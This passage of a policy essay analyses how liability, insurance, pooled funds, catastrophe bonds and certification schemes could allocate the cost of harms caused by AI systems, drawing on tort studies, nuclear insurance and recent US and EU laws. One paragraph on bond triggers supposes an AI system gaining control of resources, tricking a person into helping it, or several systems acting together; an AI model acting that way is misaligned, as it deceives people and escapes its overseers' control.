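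Carvell and colleagues studied accidental deaths from 1981 to 2004, excluding car crashes and drug overdoses. These deaths fell by 2.8% after a state restricted joint liability, which would mean about 1,400 fewer a year if every state did so. The fall reached 4.6% where the restriction had been in place for more than five years. A general improvement in safety is a less likely explanation, because deaths from car crashes and overdoses did not fall, and other accidental deaths did not fall in the two years before a reform.

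Rubin and Shepherd had found no significant effect of the same reforms. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits, and to their own adjustment for each state's long-term trend.

A 2.8% decline is large for such a broad group of deaths, because many people drown or fall without anyone being at fault. If only a fifth of these deaths could have led to a claim against two or more defendants, the reform would have to prevent 14% of those to produce the overall result. The decline was also concentrated among small children and people over 65, and death certificates don't show which landlords or contractors became more careful.

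Marchand applied the same idea to pollution in an essay for a master's fellowship at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. He compared reported releases of hazardous chemicals from industrial facilities in 49 states between 1991 and 2012. Three years after a state restricted joint liability, releases per facility were about 15% lower. The estimate after two years was similar but not statistically significant.

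This is the weakest of the studies. Marchand had only state totals, so he could not tell whether the firms with little money were the ones that cleaned up. His results for caps on punitive damages also cast doubt on the method. He found that releases were about 60% higher three years after a cap, which is hard to believe, and already some 18% higher two years before one. He usefully points out that states with strict liability for hazardous waste usually adopted joint and several liability at the same time, so either rule could explain the earlier finding that small firms caused more spills in those states.

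Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that dividing liability differently changes behaviour, and some evidence that joint liability makes the protected party less careful. But a doctor delivering a baby controls the most important precautions, whereas a start-up that buys access to a model does not control how the developer trained it.

*The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* gives the field's usual rule of thumb that joint and several liability suits cases where one party can monitor and control the others, as a main contractor can with subcontractors, while proportionate liability suits parties that act independently. A developer that sells access through an API can monitor and control its users, so it resembles the main contractor. After an open release, the developer lacks that control, and the argument for making it pay its users' shares is much weaker. It should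 still pay for faults it could have found by testing the model before release.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

All of these rules, except placing the loss on one party, require someone to turn blame into percentages. In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested how people do this when an AI system is involved (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026). They recruited 199 Americans online, and each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

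The experiment had three stages:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself.
2. They learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed the result.

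In the first stage, 36% of participants put some fault on the AI system in at least one case. They did so in 97 of the 389 judgments that passed an attention check. When participants had to reassign that fault, they gave at least part of it to the user or the victim, rather than all of it to the deployer, in 71 of the 97 judgments.

Some of this may just reflect participants scaling up everyone's share in proportion. After allowing for that, the user or the victim still gained at the deployer's expense in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

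One participant began by assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system, and ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. Suppose the loss is $100,000 and the user has no money. Under proportionate liability, the victim collects $30,000 with the final split, but would have collected $55,000 if the deployer had kept its original 40% and taken on the AI system's 15%. Under joint and several liability, the deployer would owe $75,000 with the final split, which is the whole loss less the victim's share.

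Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people adjust their findings of fault to get around rules with a sharp threshold. In some states, for example, a victim with half the fault gets nothing. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed such a threshold after participants learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned only of rules without thresholds. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before.

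Based on this evidence, they propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect victims when blame moves to a user who cannot pay, but not when it moves to the victims themselves. In 24% of the judgments that blamed the AI system, blame moved only to the victims.

The experiment's participants read short descriptions alone, without the lawyers, witnesses and other jurors of a real trial. No group answered the first question twice with the AI system still on the list, so part of the shift in blame could come from people answering differently the second time. The test of thresholds was also too small to be conclusive. For the rule that makes a defendant jointly liable at 51% of the fault, the results are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a 15-point rise in findings that favour the victim.

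The cases also treat the developer and the deployer as one company. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to divide liability by contract. That is reasonable for two large companies but not for a developer and a start-up with $1 million.

### What the new laws do

The recent laws in Europe, Colorado and California deal with different parts of the problem.

| Law | Harm | Who bears a bankrupt company's share | Can companies move the cost between themselves by contract? |
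|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury, damage to property and loss of data | The other liable companies | Mostly yes |
| Colorado's SB 189 | Discrimination in important decisions | The claimant, unless another law provides for joint liability | Not for their own discriminatory acts |
| California's AB 316, with the state's general rules | Any harm caused by AI | The other defendants for financial losses, the claimant for pain and suffering | Mostly yes |

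The European directive keeps the 1985 rules for products that reached the market before 9 December 2026. For newer products, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. This helps claimants when only the developer can see the fault.

The directive keeps liability with companies that can correct the model, because it also holds the maker of a faulty component liable. But its ban on excluding liability protects only the injured person. A wealthy intermediary that pays the cyclist $20 million can still recover no more than the developer's $100,000 cap. The directive even lets a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small software company that supplies a component. This spares a start-up from ruin but gives it less reason to improve its component.

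The directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software leaves liability with any business that builds an exempt model into a commercial product. That business can test the model and choose another, but the people who trained it are not liable under the directive for what they failed to check before release. Courts will have to decide when a large company that gives away a model to support its other products is acting commercially.

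A pharmacy that only uses someone else's chatbot is not usually a manufacturer, so a claim that it should have had a pharmacist check the answers depends on national negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law for such claims, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's carelessness caused what the AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so victims must prove that link under each country's own rules.

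Colorado's SB 189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, covers automated tools that influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and government services. From 1 January 2027, developers must tell deployers about a tool's known limitations, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). In May the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that a legal challenge by xAI could delay the start.

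The act does not create a new right to sue. In claims under existing discrimination law, the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to how far each was to blame. The act also cancels contract terms that would indemnify a company for its own discriminatory acts. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says AI vendors' contracts therefore need immediate review.

Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $1 million and the court puts 60% of the fault on the maker of the hiring software. The maker owes $600,000 and cannot make the employer repay it. The cost should stay with the maker because only the maker can retrain the software. But if the employer is bankrupt, the applicant may lose the other $400,000, because the act adds no joint and several liability.

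The act also protects a developer when a deployer uses its tool in a way the developer did not intend. That is fair if an employer ignores clear instructions and uses a writing assistant to rank applicants. But it may also reward a developer for describing its product narrowly. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excluded general chatbots whose makers did not market them for such decisions and whose terms of use prohibited that use. A developer that did not market its chatbot for these decisions could therefore qualify by adding a ban to its terms.

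California's AB 316 bars the defence that an AI system acted on its own, but a company can still argue that another person or company was at fault. The mock jurors' answers suggest that the bar matters because an AI system can't be held responsible, so the blame may fall on a user or victim who had less power than the company to prevent the harm.

California's general rules then divide the award. In a negligence case, defendants are jointly liable for financial losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share for pain and suffering. If the cyclist's $20 million were split equally between the two, a developer with 30% of the fault could owe up to $13 million. Halving a 1% chance of owing that much would save $65,000 a year on average, enough to pay for the training. If more of the award were for pain and suffering, the developer would owe less.

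### Laws that void indemnities

Colorado's rule on indemnities has a precedent in construction law. Building owners and main contractors used to require smaller firms to cover them even for accidents they had caused themselves. Most US states now restrict such clauses. Colorado's construction statute, *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5* (Public.Law), voids contract terms that make one company pay for injuries caused by another's negligence.

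The Colorado legislature wrote in the statute that making businesses responsible for their own actions would improve workplace safety. This is plausible, but no study appears to have compared injury rates before and after a state passed such a law. Researchers could make that comparison because states acted at different times, but they would need to know which building sites had used the banned clauses. For now, the better evidence is indirect. Subsidiaries polluted more after the *Bestfoods* ruling protected their parent companies from liability, and Korean manufacturers spent more on safety after they became responsible for contract workers.

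An indemnity matters most when the company giving it can pay. Suppose the intermediary in the chatbot example has $20 million and has agreed to cover the developer's 30% share as well as its own 60%. The developer then saves nothing by training the model, so the intermediary would have to pay it the full $40,000. If the law voids the indemnity, the developer saves $30,000 and needs only another $10,000 from the intermediary. The smaller payment is easier to agree on when the customer can't check whether the developer did the work.

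The ban should not cover every indemnity. A pharmacy that promises to have pharmacists review risky answers can reasonably agree to pay if it fails to, since nobody else can carry out the reviews. Colorado's construction law allows similar promises. According to *S.B. 07-087 and the Enforceability of Indemnification Provisions in Colorado Construction Contracts*, a contractor may still indemnify an owner for the faults of its own subcontractors and suppliers, and the owner may require it to buy insurance against those faults. The contractor chooses those firms and can supervise their work, whereas a pharmacy that indemnifies a developer for training mistakes has no comparable control.

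## Compulsory insurance, shared pools and protection for certified firms

Dividing liability between companies does little for victims when the harm costs more than those companies can pay. Lawmakers have therefore required some dangerous industries to arrange funding for compensation before an accident happens, from insurers, competitors or the government. Some proposals for AI would reduce the liability of developers that publish safety information or pass an audit.

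### Texas drillers who needed a bond

Once an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator has to plug it so that it does not contaminate groundwater or leak methane. This typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. A small operator can go bankrupt instead and leave the well to the state.

In 2001 Texas passed a law that required every operator to post a bond, a financial guarantee that covers damage the operator fails to pay for. Operators first needed one when they renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The bond's price depended on the operator's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

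*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records and found that many small operators then left the industry, while large ones hardly reacted. These figures come from the paper's online appendix, where each year starts in March.

| Size of operator | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
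| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Small operators caused a disproportionate share of the damage. Before the change, operators in the smaller four-fifths that left the industry abandoned about nine unplugged wells for every 100 leases they had held, compared with about two for the largest fifth. Afterwards, the rate for the smaller operators fell to about three. Across the state, newly abandoned wells fell from about 16 a month to three.

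Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The smallest 60% of operators transferred 13% of their more productive leases that year, compared with 4% in neighbouring years. The smallest 80% also cut their own output by about 5% once they had bonds. Some of the wells that closed may have cost society more than their output was worth, but a bond can also drive out a careful operator, because its price includes the cost of assessing the risk.

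The evidence on abandoned wells is the most convincing, because the drop came when departing operators first had to have bonds. The evidence on violations and blowouts is less convincing, because Boomhower measured them from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before anyone needed a bond. Operators may have prepared early, and the other state rules that changed around then were mostly procedural, but something else could explain part of the fall in violations and blowouts.

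Bonds have not stopped companies from passing old wells to financially weaker owners. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, NBER, 2026) examines wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. Five years after a transfer, idle wells were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had stayed with their owner. Buyers may have hoped to restart some of them, but wells that went to small companies were especially likely to remain unplugged.

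### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a commercial reactor takes on all liability to the public for an accident there, even if a supplier made the faulty part. Lawyers call this *channelling*. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. In return, the act limits what the nuclear industry has to pay.

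| Layer of cover | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The site's insurer | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, in equal shares | Up to $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% on the second layer | The same owners | Up to about $0.8 billion |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed amount |

The limit for one accident is therefore about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Owners pay no more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the whole second layer would take more than six years.

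Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. The insurer pays $500 million, and each reactor's share of the rest is $100 million. A company that owns only the damaged reactor pays 1% of the total, the same as a company whose reactor was running perfectly. The equal shares don't reward care, although the risk of losing its plant still gives a company a strong reason to be careful.

Shared pools give nuclear plant owners a reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Owners must join it to buy property insurance from the mutual insurer they own. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recounts that when a utility's two top executives ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent the warnings to the utility's board and the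 regulator, which led to the executives' dismissal.

American Nuclear Insurers, the only company that sells the first layer of cover, employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect plants, and it uses their ratings to set premiums. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a site with one reactor pays an average of about $1.1 million a year, or 0.2% of the $500 million of cover it buys.

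It is hard to know how much safer this has made reactors. No American accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance, and even Three Mile Island cost the insurers only about $71 million. But the government also regulates reactors closely, so a good record does not show that insurance made them safer.

The scheme did get money to people quickly. After Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, who later returned several thousand dollars they had not needed.

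### Whether a liability limit is a subsidy

Critics such as the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, call the liability limit an implicit subsidy. Without it, reactor owners would have to insure against larger accidents or risk their own assets. The Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. It involved three reactors, and the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

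Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. When the limit was about $10 billion, the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* put it at $600,000 a year for each reactor, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. An earlier federal estimate, quoted by Grist, was 50 times as high, at $30 million a year in 1991 dollars.

The lower figure is hard to check. The budget office expected a $500 billion accident three times in 100 million years, which works out at only $15,000 a year. The rest of the $600,000 must come from smaller accidents or from a mistake. If experts disagree this much after decades of running reactors, nobody can say with confidence what a similar limit for AI would be worth.

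Special rules for small reactors make their insurance cheaper but leave taxpayers and victims with more of the risk. Reactors below 100 megawatts do not contribute to the second layer. Six of them at one plant could share a policy of up to $74 million, and the government would pay for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million.

### Trout's version for AI

Trout proposed in 2024 that developers of the most advanced models should be strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The law would limit this liability and require developers to insure it. Trout argues that a limit well above what a developer can pay would make it only slightly less careful, because bankruptcy already limits its losses. The limit would make insurance affordable, and holding only one company liable would cut legal costs.

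Trout doubted that a limit far above $200 billion would make developers more careful than a lower one. That view was easier to accept when AI companies were smaller. Anthropic's valuation has since reached $965 billion, so a $200 billion limit would protect its shareholders from larger losses they could otherwise suffer. A limit would now have to be much higher to avoid weakening their incentive to prevent harm, and insurance for that amount is not available.

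Defining the insured event is another difficulty. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each level of severity needs. A release of radiation is fairly easy to identify, but if a criminal uses a model for part of a cyberattack, lawyers could argue for years about whether the model caused it.

In later work, Trout set out a narrower requirement and contrasted it with a broad one.

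| Feature | Broad requirement | Trout's narrow requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs cover | Many developers and deployers | A few leading developers |
| Harm | Mostly small, frequent accidents | Named catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Amount | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for the named catastrophes |
| Insurer | Any, including a developer's own subsidiary | Highly rated, and not owned solely by the insured developer |

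Under the broad version, Trout expects insurers to compete on price, exclude catastrophes where they can and learn little about the risk until claims come in. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own.

Under the narrow version, ordinary insurers would probably not offer enough cover. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers do not. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and return any surplus to them. Either way, one insurer would cover the whole industry, so it could pay for safety research without benefiting a rival insurer.

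Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10% of the amount covered for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A company with Anthropic's $131 billion in cash could easily afford this, but it could also pay a $2 billion claim itself. For such a company, the main benefit would be an insurer with a reason to inspect it. If inspections halved a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, they would save the insurer an average of $10 million a year, enough to pay for a small expert team.

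The insurer might still use its power badly. Trout acknowledges that where courts judge negligence by an industry's usual practice, a monopoly insurer could reduce claims by keeping that practice lax. Trout therefore prefers strict liability. A mutual insurer run by developers might also be reluctant to tell its largest member to delay a model.

### Making competitors pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that AI companies cover each other's unpaid damages, which would not necessarily require an insurer. If a developer with $20 billion caused $100 billion of harm, it would pay everything it had, and the other leading developers would divide the remaining $80 billion. Friedman models this on the funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

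Developers would have a financial reason to check on their competitors, share safety tools and agree on outside audits. Friedman suggests exempting this cooperation from antitrust law. The developer responsible for the harm would have to exhaust its own money before anyone else pays, which limits moral hazard because its owners would still lose everything.

Each company's share would depend on its risk, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue. These measures are easy to check but are poor indicators of how careful a company is. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. Any reward for the extra testing would have to come from its competitors, who may never see the tests.

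Monitoring also needs cooperation because, as with shared safety research, each firm would rather let a competitor pay for it. The nuclear industry solved this with a permanent institute, but its members mostly ran similar reactors and did not race each other to release new ones. AI developers guard their methods from each other, and a group that can inspect competitors could also use safety rules to slow down a newcomer.

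The pool could run out of money just when victims need it, because a disaster large enough to bankrupt one leading developer would probably reduce the value of the others. Friedman also accepts that the scheme has little effect if courts rarely find AI companies liable.

### A state insurer with fees for each training run

No company or insurer could pay for the worst disasters, so Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed a government scheme. Developers would pay a fee before training any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. If the fee reflected the danger, developers could pay less by reducing it. The fee would replace Weil's punitive damages and would not depend on a smaller accident happening first.

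The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, it would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Part of the reward is

*ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share that respondents predicted)*

If 30% of experts choose an answer and the group had predicted 15%, the answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If the group had predicted 45%, it scores about −0.41. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to be honest too.

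Developers have an incentive to collude in understating the risk. Trout proposes fining collusion, rewarding whistleblowers and making sure independent experts greatly outnumber developers. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. These measures don't help if the experts are honest but wrong, and years may pass without a disaster that would reveal their error.

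Trout criticises the old government fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's power output, which gave owners no reason to take other precautions. The AI fee Trout recommends has a similar weakness, because it is based on computing power, with an adjustment for efficient algorithms. Two developers using the same amount of computing power could pay the same fee even if one tested its model far more carefully. To reward that care, the survey would have to assess each developer separately, and its respondents would need inside information.

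The fees could at least pay for research that every developer can use. Trout suggests *quadratic financing*, which gives a project with contributions *c₁*, *c₂* and so on a total budget of

*(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²*

If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. This favours research that several developers value, although they could cheat by funding each other's projects.

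### Investors who lose money after a disaster

Insurers already use *catastrophe bonds* to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive high interest. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) want AI developers to issue similar bonds. Reti runs a company that measures AI risk, so he would benefit from such a market.

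A developer's payments would depend partly on a safety index based on outside audits. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year, and that investors would charge an additional four to six times that amount because the risk is so uncertain. If the additional charge were five times the expected loss, a developer would pay $12 million a year on a $100 million bond. If the developer halved the risk and the index recorded this, its payments would fall by $6 million, although the expected loss would fall by only $1 million. Developers could therefore save a lot by reducing risk, but only through precautions that the index measures.

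The money available would be modest at first. Reti and Weil estimate that five developers could together support $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most 2.5% of a $20 billion disaster. The bonds might also be harder to sell because investors could lose money on them and on their AI shares at the same time.

The conditions for payment are the hardest part to write. If payment depended on a court awarding damages, it could take years. Tying payment to a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the event might not match the harm people suffer. One reader asked what would happen if the system tricked a person into helping it, or if several developers' systems acted together. Investors would have a strong incentive to exploit such gaps to avoid paying.

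### Immunity in return for disclosure

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when licensed professionals use their products to serve clients. The text in the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) requires a developer to publish three things before release:

- a *model card* describing the training data, tests, limits and safeguards
- the instructions and guiding documents that shape the model's behaviour
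- clear guidance for professionals on known weaknesses and suitable uses

The developer would lose its protection for reckless or deliberate misconduct. It would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new fault, and would be liable for later harm that a missing update caused.

Senator Lummis argues in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that legal uncertainty discourages investment in professional AI, and that doctors and lawyers need to know how well AI tools perform to choose them well. A pharmacist who knows that a chatbot often misses drug interactions can check its answers or buy a different chatbot.

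But a developer can disclose a fault without fixing it. If a pharmacist used the medicines chatbot to advise a customer who then hit the cyclist, the bill would apparently protect the developer even from a claim by the cyclist, who never saw the documents. It could also protect the intermediary, since the bill's definition of a developer includes companies that sell a product under their own brand. Neither company would then save anything in damages by spending the $40,000 on training, unless a court considered it reckless to leave the fault in place. The pharmacist would have to pay for any mistake they didn't catch.

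### How California weakened its promise to certified firms

In March 2025, California's SB 813 offered civil immunity for AI products that private organisations had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the much narrower May version, in which a certificate would only create a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. A victim could try to disprove that presumption.

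The version of SB 813 that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 contains no liability shield. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that meets a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Developers do not have to get an audit. A state agency must set criteria for recognising qualified auditors by January 2028.

Supporters of the original bill wanted developers to know in advance what the law required. The Office of Senator McNerney, the bill's sponsor, said developers could choose whether to meet the standards and would lose their certificates if they fell short. Critics worried that developers would pay for certificates instead of making their products safer. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* was broadly interested in the idea but urged caution over who would certify that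 a company was making a genuine effort.

Which side is right depends on how strong liability was to begin with. Suppose certification gives full immunity and requires one $40,000 round of chatbot training and a $10,000 audit. A second round would prevent another $50,000 of expected harm, but auditors do not ask for it.

| Chance that victims would win without the certificate | Developer's choice without it | Expected harm | Developer's choice with immunity on offer | Expected harm |
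|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Two rounds, total cost $130,000 | $50,000 | Certificate, total cost $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 30% | No training, total cost $60,000 | $200,000 | Certificate, total cost $50,000 | $100,000 |

Immunity doubles the harm where lawsuits work well and halves it where they usually fail. It has no effect on the start-up with $1 million, which will not pay $50,000 for protection because it expects to lose only $10,000 a year.

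SB 813 as signed avoids doubling the harm. If an audit reduced victims' chance of winning only from 100% to 90%, the second round would still save the developer $45,000, and the developer would still buy it. But the audit would save the developer only $5,000 in damages, which is less than it costs. Few developers may want an audit unless customers or insurers ask for one.

Auditor independence matters under any version. California lets auditors accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess and bars payment that depends on the result, but an auditor can still lose its next contract for being strict. Another new law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. BSA, a software industry group, objected to SB 813 because California's standards might differ from international ones, creating more work for companies that sell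 worldwide.

### Comparing the designs

An inspector who visits before an accident can see precautions that a court could never reconstruct afterwards. Schemes that use an inspector with money at stake therefore have an advantage over those that rely on published documents or model size.

| Design | Money for victims | Reward for precautions a court cannot see | Cost to small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
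| Compulsory insurance or bonds for every firm | Up to the required cover | Good if insurers inspect and adjust prices | High, and some will close |
| Trout's narrow requirement | At least $2 billion from each leading developer's insurer | Good if the insurer inspects closely | None for firms outside the frontier |
| Friedman's shared liability | Whatever the other developers can pay | Only through pressure from competitors | Heavy for a small frontier developer, none for others |
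| State insurer | Government funds | Weak if fees depend on computing power | None below the threshold |
| Catastrophe bonds | $350 million to $500 million at first | Good for whatever the index measures | High if the law requires them |
| RISE Act | Mainly the professional's money and insurance | None | Low |
| SB 813 as signed | No change | Little | None unless the firm wants an audit |

The schemes designed for catastrophes would not help most people injured by a small company. Compulsory insurance priced by risk would lead the medicines start-up to put its chatbot through two rounds of training, which together with the premium would cost $130,000 a year. If the chatbot earned $150,000 a year before these costs, the start-up would stay in business with a safer product. If it earned $100,000, the start-up would close, as many small Texas drillers did. Under Trout's narrow requirement, the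 start-up could carry on without training or insurance.
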